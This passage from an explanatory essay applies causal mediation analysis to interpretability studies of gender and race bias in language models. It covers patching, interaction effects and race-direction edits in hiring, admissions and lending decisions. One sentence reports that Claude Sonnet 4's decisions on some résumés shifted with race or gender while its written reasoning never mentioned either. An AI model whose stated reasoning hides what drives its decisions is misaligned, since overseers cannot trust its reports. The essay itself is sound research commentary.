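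indirect effect = E[ Y(0, Z(1)) / Y(0, Z(0)) ] − 1
```

The total effect in the example is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect is measured by leaving "nurse" in the text and giving only the mediator the value it had in the "man" run. The direct effect is measured by putting "man" in the text and holding the mediator at its "nurse" value.

The total effect reflects more than bias. If a model assigned equal probability to "he" and "she" after "nurse", Y would start at 1, and the edit would still have a total effect of about 12, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. Vig and colleagues built 2,873 prompts of this kind from 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.1 in the same network with random weights, so training must have produced the effect. The exact figure is less informative, because an average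 of ratios depends heavily on the few prompts where Y starts smallest.

They also studied attention heads. A head is a part of a layer that brings in information from other positions in the text, and its attention weights determine how much comes from each. The prompts were longer, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The exposure was the pronoun, and the outcome was the ratio of the probability of "was screaming", which fits the farmer, to that of "was caring", which fits the nurse. Changing "she" to "he" raised this ratio by an average of 25% in the small model.

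### How few components?

Changing 4% of the small model's neurons had as large an effect as changing all of them, and changing the attention weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as changing all 144. Vig and colleagues concluded that a small part of the network carries the gender effects. The neurons with the largest effects were in the first layer and in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word before the first layer.

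The design partly explains the embedding result. Replacing every number in the embedding of "nurse" with those of "man" is the same as changing the word, so changing the embedding alone must be able to produce the whole effect. The embedding has 768 numbers in this model, more than the roughly 400 neurons that make up 4% of the total. But the design doesn't fully explain the concentration, because the 100 strongest neurons for edits to the gender-neutral "person" were spread over most of the layers, with only about 30 in the embedding and first layer.

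The other 134 heads may also have effects that cancel out, so the result for heads doesn't show that they do nothing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from another task. The small GPT-2 has to continue a sentence in which John and Mary went to a shop and John gave a bottle of milk to someone. The right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified 26 heads that perform this task. Replacing their outputs with outputs from a sentence with three different names lowered the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered them by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the 26 were working normally, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the 26 had been replaced.

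The effects of single components therefore may not predict the effect of a set. Vig and colleagues chose sets in two ways: by taking the components with the strongest individual effects, and by adding one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased the joint effect. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third method. It makes each head's attention weights a mixture of its own weights and those from the edited prompt, adjusts all the mixtures together, and gradually forces each mixture to become entirely one or the other.

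The table gives the average proportional change in the outcome ratio when each method chose 10% of the heads, on one of Vig and colleagues' sets of pronoun prompts. A dash means the search would have taken more than two days.

| Model | Best of 1,000 random sets | Strongest individual heads | Heads added one by one | All heads adjusted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
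| GPT-2 medium | 0.190 | 0.374 | 0.391 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.064 | 0.089 | – | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.322 | 0.279 | – | 0.752 |

Individual ranking worked almost as well as the other methods in three of the models. In Llama it did worse than the best random set, and the joint search found heads with nearly three times the effect. Even where the methods do equally well, they can choose different heads. In the small GPT-2, individual ranking and the joint search shared only 44% of the heads that either chose, so there may not be a unique set of heads that carries gender bias. The searches are also designed to find the set that moves the ratio furthest, not to measure how much of a gap that set carries.

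### Which run receives the edit

Vig and colleagues' indirect effect puts the exposed mediator value into an unexposed run. The IDIE among the exposed does the opposite, because it keeps the exposure in place and asks what changes when the mediator looks unexposed. On an ordinary difference scale, the two versions differ by an interaction:

```
interaction = [ Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0)) ]  −  [ Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) ]
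```

The first bracket is the mediator's effect in the exposed run, and the second is its effect in the unexposed run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain how the two can differ. If an answer needs two heads working together, disrupting either head in a normal run destroys the answer, but restoring only one of them in a disrupted run doesn't recover it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, but disrupting only one has no effect.

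The difference was large for one head in the task about John and Mary. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted the head's normal output into the run with three different names, the log-odds of the right name rose by 2.58. When they removed that output from a normal run, the log-odds fell by only 0.29. Reporting the first number as the effect of removing the head would overstate that effect almost ninefold.

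Vig and colleagues found that, for the strongest heads in their study, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which implies little interaction. This surprised them because GPT-2 is far from linear. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that the interaction is limited by how far the edit moves the head, how far it moves the rest of the state, and how sharply the remaining computation curves. Swapping a single pronoun moves the head and the rest of the state only a little. Even so, when they ranked all the heads by each version of the indirect effect on gender-bias prompts, the rank correlation was only 0.60. Messages from two real users usually differ by much more than a pronoun, so I don't expect the effects to add up in that case.

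### Setting an activation and observing one

An experimenter who has both prompts can compute Y(1, Z(0)) exactly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that no statistical inference is needed for a single prompt because the network has no internal randomness, so a given input and edit always produce the same activations and output.

Setting an activation also removes the confounding of mediator and outcome. The heart-failure study needed assumption A1 because the researchers saw each patient either with or without medication. In a model, the experimenter can set Z to z for every prompt, even those that would naturally give another value, and observe Y^z. This works like randomising a treatment, because the text no longer determines which value of Z the later layers receive.

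Recording activations across many prompts doesn't have this advantage, because the text still determines both the activation and the output, often by separate routes. A neuron's activation can therefore predict that the model will output "she" without contributing to that output. Vig and colleagues made the same criticism of probing, in which researchers train a classifier to read a property such as gender from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

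Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how far observational methods can mislead. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features out of many thousands. In one example, Google's Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that an observational method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter the size of the first.

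Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, they also tried to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the score of the answer. A regression of the score on the feature's recorded activation got the direction right in 17% to 35% of cases. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, got it right in 91% to 97%. The regression used only the activation at the last position, so it predicted no change for any feature that was never active there. This is probably part of the reason it did worse than a coin toss.

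More recordings may not help, because some combinations of activations never occur. If two neurons always rise and fall together, no number of ordinary prompts can show which of them affects the answer. Guo and colleagues prove that this problem, called a failure of support, can leave even the direction of an intervention's effect undetermined. In the groups of similar prompts they compared, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the variation they had observed. However, each group had at most eleven prompts, and larger groups would have covered more.

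The other requirements still apply when the activation can be set. Vig and colleagues' edit is well defined, because they specify the neurons and the run that supplies their values, but the support requirement is only partly met. Each inserted value came from a real run, but a real prompt might never produce it together with the rest of the "nurse" state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, add that a patch may activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant, and complain that researchers rarely state such assumptions. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on assumptions. They report the same result for thirty more papers, but the coders for those worked from titles and abstracts, which could hardly contain such a section.

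### A whole layer or a single head

How much of the gap runs through Z depends heavily on how much of the network Z includes. Suppose that Z is the entire state of a layer, at every position in the text. The later layers receive nothing else, so a run that takes this state from another prompt of the same length must end in that prompt's output:

```
Y(0, Z(1)) = Y(1, Z(1))
```

The indirect effect then equals the total effect at every layer and for every kind of gap, so the result gives no information specific to gender.

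Part of a layer's state can be enough to carry an effect. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) copied the state at the last position from one question to another in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Copying it before layer 13 left the second question's answer unchanged, while copying it after layer 27 usually made the model give the first question's answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports a similar result for steering. The experimenters added a direction early in the model, and subtracting the resulting change at any middle layer they tried removed essentially the whole effect. They conclude that the layer's state transmits the effect, as one would expect from the architecture.

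Setting a single head or direction is more informative, but the rest of the state still carries the exposure. Each head adds its output to a running total that passes to the later layers, so a head's effect can depend on what else is in the total. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that inserting one head's output into an otherwise disrupted state had almost no effect. The experimenters could see what the heads in layer 14 did only when they also restored the preceding layer's state at the same position.

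Some of the activations that carry the exposure also feed into Z. The edited word changes such an activation, L, which then affects the answer both through Z and by other routes. This makes L an exposure-affected confounder, like the mother's mental health in the background section. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) notes that data on people cannot in general identify natural effects in this situation, even if researchers have recorded L. In a network, researchers can still compute these effects by patching. But the patched run leaves L at its exposed value, so the result is the effect of changing Z at that value of L, and the effect might differ at another.

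### Drawing the mediator at random

Vig and colleagues' prompts come in pairs, so every run has its own counterpart. With real users, the experimenter can't observe the message the same person would have written as a member of another group, and so has to take the unexposed value of Z from other people's messages. This is the random draw in the definition of the interventional effect, and it is made without regard to whatever else is in the user's own run.

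To see what can go wrong, suppose a model receives 100 prompts, each in an exposed and an unexposed version, and 50 of the prompts contain a risky request. One head's output, Z, is 1 if it signals caution and 0 otherwise. The rest of the state, R, is 1 if the request is risky and 0 otherwise. The answer is harmful when the request is risky and the head does not signal caution (R = 1 and Z = 0).

| Version of the prompts | Risky prompts with Z = 1 | Harmless prompts with Z = 1 | Harmful answers |
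|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 20% |
| Unexposed | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 10% |

The gap is 10 percentage points, and the head is responsible for all of it. Now suppose that an experimenter runs the exposed prompts again and replaces Z in one of four ways:

| New value of Z in the exposed runs | Harmful answers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt's unexposed value | 10% | −10 |
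| A random draw from all unexposed values | 30% | +10 |
| A random draw from all exposed values | 35% | +15 |
| A random draw from unexposed prompts of the same risk | 10% | −10 |

In the second row, drawing Z from the unexposed group's distribution makes the model more harmful, even though that group has more caution signals. This happens because the draw doesn't depend on whether a prompt is risky. In the unexposed group, 40% of all prompts have Z = 1, and all of them are risky. After the draw, 40% of the risky prompts and 40% of the harmless ones have Z = 1, though the harmless ones don't need the signal. The other 60% of the 50 risky prompts get harmful answers, which makes 30.

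The third row shows that shuffling alone raises harmful answers from 20% to 35%, even though the exposed prompts keep their own group's distribution and the share with Z = 1 stays at 30%. The interventional indirect effect compares the rates of harmful answers in the two shuffled groups, 30% and 35%, so the unexposed distribution would appear to reduce harm by 5 points. An analyst who only recorded the activations and applied Rytgaard and colleagues' formula without adjusting for risk would find a reduction of only 2.9 points. This is because harmful answers occur in 20 of the 70 exposed prompts with Z = 0 and in none with Z = 1, and the unexposed distribution raises the share with Z = 1 by 10 points.

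These answers differ because the effect of Z depends on R. If Z and R each added separately to the chance of harm, shuffling would not change the average. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) makes the corresponding point about people, that natural and interventional effects coincide when the mediator does not interact with a confounder that the exposure affects. Shuffling also matters less if the prompts in a group are nearly identical. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and varied the count of each. They replaced the outputs of between 1 and 12 heads with averages from the opposite condition, which discards anything specific to a prompt. This still came within about 3% to 24% of reproducing the effect of changing the counts.

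Including risk in the covariates solves the problem in the invented example. The last row of the table draws Z only from prompts of the same risk, so the caution signals stay with the risky prompts, and the formula for recorded data then also gives −10. Risk would also count as allowable in Jackson's sense, since a model should be more cautious about risky requests. For real messages, someone has to find which features of the text matter in the way risk does here, which a later section discusses.

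Matching on R is a less complete solution if the exposure also changes R. Suppose the model more often fails to register a risky request when it comes from an exposed user, and the head then gives no caution signal. Matching would leave out every signal lost because the model missed the risk, as adjusting for kidney disease would narrow the effect in the heart-failure example. Without matching, the draw would scatter the signals as before. An experimenter with paired prompts can avoid this choice by giving each run the value from its own counterpart, but must write both versions of the message.

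## Race directions in hiring and admissions decisions

An engineer who has found an activation that carries part of a group gap must also decide what to change it to, and for whom. The IDIE among the exposed implies shifting the exposed group's values to match those of comparable unexposed people and leaving everyone else's unchanged. Two 2025 studies that edited representations of race in language models instead gave applicants of every race the same value. This narrowed most of the gaps they measured, but it also changed decisions about applicants whom a one-sided shift would not have affected.

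### Averaging over a race subspace

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests two small models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, on decisions about invented applicants. Each admissions prompt named one of 20 US universities and gave the applicant's grade average, number of student clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. Each hiring prompt named one of 40 jobs and gave the applicant's experience, degree and referrals. The exposure is the race that the applicant's name suggests, the covariates are the rest of the profile, and the outcome is the model's "yes" or "no".

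Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. To summarize such differences, Nguyen and Tan gave each profile a White, a Black, a Latino and an Asian name in turn, took the standard deviation of the four decisions, and averaged it over all profiles. The resulting bias score runs from 0 to 50. A profile with mixed decisions contributes either 43 or 50, so Gemma's score of 13.5 in admissions means that the name mattered for between 27% and 31% of profiles. (Like a flip rate, the score also counts reactions to particular names.)

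Instructions to be fair did not help. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its admissions score to 19.6, where 0 is best. Telling it that affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision produced a score of 0, but only because Gemma rejected everyone.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for the mediator with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an activation does the work of a given input:

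1. Take two prompts with different names and different qualifications, a source and a target.
2. Put the source's name into the target prompt and record the model's answer.
3. Run the target prompt with its own name, but patch in the source run's activation within a candidate subspace only.
4. Adjust the subspace until step 3 gives the answer from step 2 as often as possible.

The last position of the prompt worked best. In admissions, the subspace learned in layer 10 of Gemma's 18 layers gave the right answer for 85% of test pairs, compared with about 50% by chance. LLaMA's best result was under 75%. These subspaces are large, with 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA.

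To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. The table gives acceptance rates in percent before and after this change.

| Model and task | Bias score | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 → 5.8 | 58.0 → 59.5 | 49.8 → 62.8 | 51.8 → 61.8 | 62.0 → 57.5 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 → 5.3 | 63.8 → 66.0 | 62.0 → 67.5 | 62.3 → 67.3 | 69.5 → 66.0 |
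| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 → 9.6 | 56.0 → 50.0 | 51.3 → 52.8 | 51.5 → 54.8 | 50.5 → 56.0 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 → 37.8 | 83.0 → 19.8 | 65.8 → 68.8 | 78.8 → 54.5 | 50.0 → 84.5 |

Gemma's score fell by 57.5% in admissions and 37.9% in hiring. But the edit overshot in admissions, where White names went from 12 points ahead of Black names to 5 points behind. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, Asian names went from 33 points ahead of White names to 65 points behind.

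Everyone has the same values in the subspace after averaging, so the remaining gaps must come from the other dimensions or from other positions in the prompt that later layers still use. One of Nguyen and Tan's control experiments shows that the other positions matter. They replaced Gemma's entire activation at the last position with its average, so nothing there distinguished one applicant from another. Gemma still admitted 61% of White names and 48% of Black names. With the subspace averaged, White names therefore led by 13 points when the rest of the activation was averaged too, and Black names led by 5 points when it was not. The mediator thus interacts strongly with the rest of the activation, which makes "the share of the gap in the subspace" hard to define.

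Deleting the subspace instead of averaging it reduced the admissions score further, to 2.6. In hiring, deleting the subspace made Gemma reject every applicant. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect, probably because both edits produce activations unlike those from any real prompt.

### Realistic prompts and the midpoint edit

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used larger models and real résumés. They gave each of 111 information technology workers' résumés names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They then prompted the models to decide whether to interview the candidate, and included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt.

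The gaps in interview rates were small with a plain prompt. They grew when Karvonen and Marks added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, text from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points on average, and by 15 with one of the instructions. Every clear gap the added details produced favoured Black over White candidates or women over men, in both open models and commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. White and male candidates are therefore the exposed groups here. Deleting the passages on diversity from Meta's careers page left gaps of similar size.

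Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

Twelve points is at the high end of what audits of recent models have found. Gao and colleagues found no gap larger than 3 points in any model released since mid-2024. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) paired résumés from Karvonen and Marks's collection with job descriptions and mostly found gaps of 3 to 5 points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 points, depending on how the edit conveyed gender. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so 12 points may not be typical of real screening.

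To find a race direction, they used prompts from an older study of discrimination, which contains 116 decision scenarios written by a language model. At each layer they averaged the activations for each racial group, subtracted one average from the other, divided every component by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u. An activation v then has a projection Z, a single number that gives its position along u. The edit moves every projection to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, m₁ and m₀:

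```
Z  = ⟨v, u⟩
b  = (m₁ + m₀) / 2
v′ = v + (b − Z) u
```

Karvonen and Marks applied this at every layer and every position of the prompt, for race and gender together. The next table gives interview rates, in percent, with Meta's careers text, averaged over the four instructions. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check for damage to the model's other abilities.

| Model | Black names | White names | Black minus White (points) | MMLU score |
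|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 45.5 → 32.7 | 33.9 → 33.2 | +11.6 → −0.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 58.6 → 67.1 | 48.3 → 66.9 | +10.3 → +0.2 | 73.2 → 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85.1 → 86.9 | 81.2 → 86.5 | +3.8 → +0.5 | 77.3 → 76.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 80.7 → 79.1 | 78.5 → 79.5 | +2.1 → −0.5 | 75.7 → 75.2 |

The remaining racial gaps are all under one point. Across all their tests, Karvonen and Marks report gaps that are typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. On individual instructions, Mistral favoured White names by as much as 3.2 points after the edit, and Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4.

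Setting the projection to the midpoint barely reduced general ability in two of the models, but it lowered Gemma-3 12B's MMLU score by 3.7 points. Setting it to zero instead worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

Only Gemma-2 came close to the result that the name "midpoint edit" suggests, in which each group's interview rate moves halfway toward the other's. Mistral's interview rate fell by 13 percentage points for Black candidates and did not rise for White candidates, while Gemma-3 12B's rate rose substantially for both groups.

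### Moving both groups or only one

In an invented example, the projections on a race direction average +2 in the exposed group and −2 in the unexposed group. The model approves 40% of exposed and 50% of unexposed applicants, and each unit of projection lowers the approval rate by 2 points. The one-sided shift that corresponds to the IDIE among the exposed is

```
v′ = v + (m₀ − m₁) u        for exposed applicants only
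```

It moves the exposed group down by 4 units and leaves the unexposed group where it is. The midpoint edit sets everyone's projection to 0.

| | Exposed | Unexposed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| One-sided shift | 48% | 50% | 2 points |
| Midpoint edit | 44% | 46% | 2 points |

The shift and the midpoint edit leave the same gap but affect different people. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the shift adds 80 approvals in the exposed group and removes none. The midpoint edit adds 40 in the exposed group and removes 40 in the other. An employer with a fixed number of interviews might prefer the midpoint edit because it doesn't change the total.

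The IDIE among the exposed is the 8-point gain in the second row. A report that gives only the remaining gap omits this gain. In their work on bullied adolescents, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a remaining disparity is a comparison between two groups, not an effect. The disparity removed by a one-sided intervention is an effect because it compares the same group with and without the change.

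Even the remaining gaps agree only if a unit of projection costs both groups the same. Let c₁ be the cost per unit in the exposed group and c₀ the cost in the unexposed group:

```
remaining gap after the one-sided shift = 10 − 4c₁
remaining gap after the midpoint edit   = 10 − 2c₁ − 2c₀
```

With c₁ = 2 and c₀ = 1, the shift leaves 2 points of the gap and the midpoint edit leaves 4. With c₀ = 3, the midpoint edit closes the gap, while the shift still leaves 2 points. So a successful midpoint edit does not show that changing the exposed group's representation would close the gap.

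Mistral may be an extreme case. Moving its exposed group, the White candidates, to the midpoint had little effect. If moving them the rest of the way had as little effect, the IDIE among the exposed would be close to zero, although the midpoint edit removed the whole gap. This extrapolation is rough, because the edit changed gender as well as race and affected every word of the prompt. An experimenter could settle the question by moving only the White-named résumés, using the projections from their Black-named twins.

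The midpoint edit also removes the spread of values within each group, which matters when the effect isn't linear. Suppose the model approves 60% of applicants with a projection below −3 and 40% of everyone else. Half of the unexposed applicants are at −4 and half at 0, while half of the exposed applicants are at 0 and half at +4. The averages are still −2 and +2, and the approval rates are still 50% and 40%. Moving the exposed group down by 4 gives it the unexposed group's distribution and closes the gap by raising its approval rate to 50%. The midpoint edit sets everyone to 0, which closes the gap by lowering the unexposed group's rate to 40% and doesn't improve any exposed applicant's chance of approval.

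Karvonen and Marks computed the midpoint from the synthetic scenarios, so the two groups' average projections on the résumés may fall on the same side of it. If the groups averaged +5 and +1 instead of +2 and −2, and each unit lowered the approval rate by 2 points, setting everyone to 0 would raise their approval rates by 10 and 2 points. That would fit Gemma-3 12B's higher interview rates for both races, although general damage to the model could also have raised them.

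*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if only one group's activations may change, the smallest edit that equalizes the two groups' averages is to add the difference between those averages, as in the shift above. The IDIE among the exposed requires the whole distribution to match. Adding the difference achieves this if both distributions are bell-shaped with equal spread, as *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes. Otherwise, the edit must also rescale the activations. For toxic and non-toxic text, *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports that adding a vector at its best-performing strength gave less overlap with the target distribution than an edit that also rescales.

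Singh and colleagues tested both versions on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, by moving the representations of men's biographies towards those of women's. They trained a classifier to predict each person's profession and measured how differently it performed for men and women with the same profession. With Llama 2 7B, matching the averages barely changed this gap (0.143 to 0.139), but matching the spread as well reduced it to 0.085. With GPT-2, matching the averages produced most of the reduction (0.168 to 0.094), and matching the spread as well reduced the gap to 0.070. Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. Because they trained a new classifier after each edit, these results are about what information the representations contain, and a model's own decisions might respond differently.

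A one-sided edit requires knowing each person's group. Singh and colleagues used a small network that predicted gender from the activations with 96.8% accuracy. An employer using this edit would have to guess each applicant's race and then treat applicants differently because of it, which is a strong practical argument for the midpoint edit.

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, compared changing only the disadvantaged group's data with changing everyone's. They aimed for the nearest distribution on which the most accurate classifier would treat the groups equally, which need not be the unexposed group's distribution. In one simulated case, changing everyone's data reached that target with much less distortion than changing only the disadvantaged group's, so the smallest edit may not be the one that affects the fewest people.

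### What else a race direction contains

A direction computed by subtracting averages contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. In synthetic prompts, the only difference may be a name or a stated race, but names also suggest class and age. Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce the effect of changing a name, whatever the reason for that effect. Many of their Asian names consist of two words, such as "Li Wei", while the other names have one, so the subspace could also reflect the length of a name.

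Testing a direction in a new setting can help show what it contains. Averaging in Nguyen and Tan's admissions subspace reduced the bias score in Gemma's hiring decisions from 7.3 to 2.7. The method failed when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list. Acceptance rates fell from about 40% to between 1% and 5%, so in the new format the subspace must have contained something Gemma needed to accept applicants. In LLaMA, averaging in the subspace from one task made the model accept every applicant in the other task, which again gives a perfect bias score.

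A third test replaced the name with a statement of the applicant's race. Averaging reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the whole activation did about as well. Without any edit, Gemma accepted only 19% of applicants described as White, compared with 57% of those described as Black and 71% of those described as Latino, even though it had favoured applicants with White names. If a White name and the word "White" push the decision in opposite directions, it is hard to see how one subspace could represent race in both prompts.

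Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's subspace. They were found with short synthetic scenarios and still worked on long résumés, in three large model families and with several company descriptions. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios and all positions, while Nguyen and Tan fitted hundreds of dimensions to decisions in one template, at the position where the model is about to answer. A subspace fitted this way may capture a name's effect on that particular decision more than it captures race.

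In one test of transfer, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and signalled race through membership of a college alumni network. The network was either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The two pairs of colleges are in the same two cities and have broadly similar academic standing. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the midpoint edit, they favoured candidates from the other two colleges by 1.0 and 2.1 points, respectively.

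The synthetic scenarios signalled race through names and explicit statements, so the direction was not fitted to these colleges. Karvonen and Marks regard the edit's success as their strongest evidence that the models inferred race from the college. The result supports that reading, but the edit removes every difference along the direction, whatever caused it. If prestige also separated Howard and Georgetown along this direction, the edit would have removed that difference too. Editing a random direction by the same amount would show how much of the reduction comes from disturbing the model in general. Comparing two historically Black colleges of different prestige would also help, since an edit that removes only race should not change the gap between them.

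Whether removing a proxy is a mistake depends on what it stands for, so a researcher has to decide which differences are, in Jackson's terms, allowable. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model, QwQ-32B, was 4 points more likely to interview candidates whose résumés showed Spanish ability. Speaking Spanish correlates with ethnicity, but it is also a skill that some jobs need. If an ethnicity direction included Spanish ability, the midpoint edit would remove credit for the skill from everyone who has it, and the smaller gap between ethnic groups would look like an improvement.

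Leaving the proxies in can also widen the difference between groups. In the *PopResume* audit by Yu and colleagues, the effect of race on Llama-3.1-8B's scores for software developers was −0.96 points through the content of the résumé and +0.55 points by other routes, for a total of −0.41. An edit that removed only the +0.55 effect would more than double the difference.

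## Equal approval rates, different representations

The models in the previous section favoured one group, but a model can also treat two groups alike while representing them differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found this in three open models asked to decide on mortgage applications. Adding a large multiple of the difference in representation made one of the models deny nearly all the applicants with White names whom it had approved. They conclude that audits of outputs alone can miss bias.

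Tripathy and Buckmann, of the Bank of England, wrote 1,500 pairs of loan applications. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in the applicant's name. They drew the names from 15 typically Black and 15 typically White names. In real lending records, such as those from New York, the two groups' finances also differ. The exposure is a Black-associated name (A = 1), the covariates are the rest of the application, and the outcome is approval. The mediator is the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

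The main model, Google's Gemma-3 12B, approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. It approved only the application with the White name in 12 of them and only the one with the Black name in 10 (p = 0.83). With so few differing pairs, a true gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points in either direction is unlikely. The model's preference for approval was also not clearly stronger for either group of names. The model did respond to credit scores, so it was using information in the applications.

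To compare the representations, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the White-named activation from the Black-named one in each pair and averaged the results. The length of this difference vector, μ, rose from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They describe this as the model amplifying a demographic signal, but the difference grew roughly in step with the activations themselves between layer 24, where its growth begins, and layer 46, where it peaks. At both layers, μ was about 1% of the size of a typical activation.

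### Turning approvals into denials

The steering tests used 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names. Adding a multiple of μ to an activation pushed it towards the Black average, and subtracting one pushed it towards the White average. The multiples ranged from 5 to 40.

| Applications | Push towards | Possible change | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
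| White names, approved | Black average | Denial | Nearly all change at 40 multiples in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black names, approved | White average | Denial | Few change |
| White names, denied | Black average | Approval | Few change |
| Black names, denied | White average | Approval | Few change |

Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the contrast between the first and last rows as a directional bias, because the Black signal causes denials while the White signal doesn't cause approvals. However, the number of changed decisions also depends on how close each application was to the threshold. If many denied applicants had very poor credit, a push that raised everyone's chances equally could still leave most of them below the threshold. Comparing how far each push moved the model toward approval or denial, instead of counting changed decisions, would avoid this problem.

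In the second row, an equally long push in the opposite direction, on almost the same applications, turned few approvals into denials. So the denials in the first row are probably not damage that any push of that length would cause.

Their placebo test is less informative. They computed difference vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group, and these changed far fewer approvals. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, so multiplying one by 40 produced a smaller perturbation, and the paper does not report scaling them to the same length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use a stricter control, averaging the differences between randomly paired prompts and comparing all directions at equal strength.

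Tripathy and Buckmann also added the vector from layer 46 to the activations at layer 24. Adding ten times this vector turned every approval into a denial. They infer that the late-layer difference carries information relevant to the decision, even though steering in the late layers themselves had little effect. But the layer-46 vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so adding ten times its length may change the activations more than adding 40 times the layer-24 vector.

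When the main tests were repeated on Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, both models approved the two groups at similar rates, and the difference between the groups' activations again grew across the layers. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen, where steering mostly changed decisions about applicants with Black names and worked in later layers. An auditor therefore couldn't infer from Gemma which group steering would affect more in another model.

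The Llama result is unreliable. Tripathy and Buckmann forced every model to answer "A" for approve or "B" for deny by blocking all other tokens. At the layers where steering affected Llama, the two letters had a combined probability below 0.5 before the blocking, so the steered model would mostly have written something else. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Llama's smaller size may be the reason.

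### Forty times the observed difference

Adding μ once to the White-named activations gives them the same average as the Black-named ones. Adding it 40 times goes far beyond that:

```
average(White) +  1 × μ  =  average(Black)
average(White) + 40 × μ  =  average(Black) + 39 × μ
```

μ is about 1% of the size of an activation, so 40μ is about 40%. The smallest multiple Tripathy and Buckmann tried was 5, so they never tested a difference of the size the names produce.

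The problem of support arises again here, because the data may contain no application with a value near 40 multiples. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report how much individual applications vary along μ. If they vary by two or three multiples, 40 is far outside the range of both groups. If they vary more widely, something other than race would have to produce the variation. For example, if applications with poor credit lie further along μ, the push could make a good application look like a poor one, and the denial would have little to do with race.

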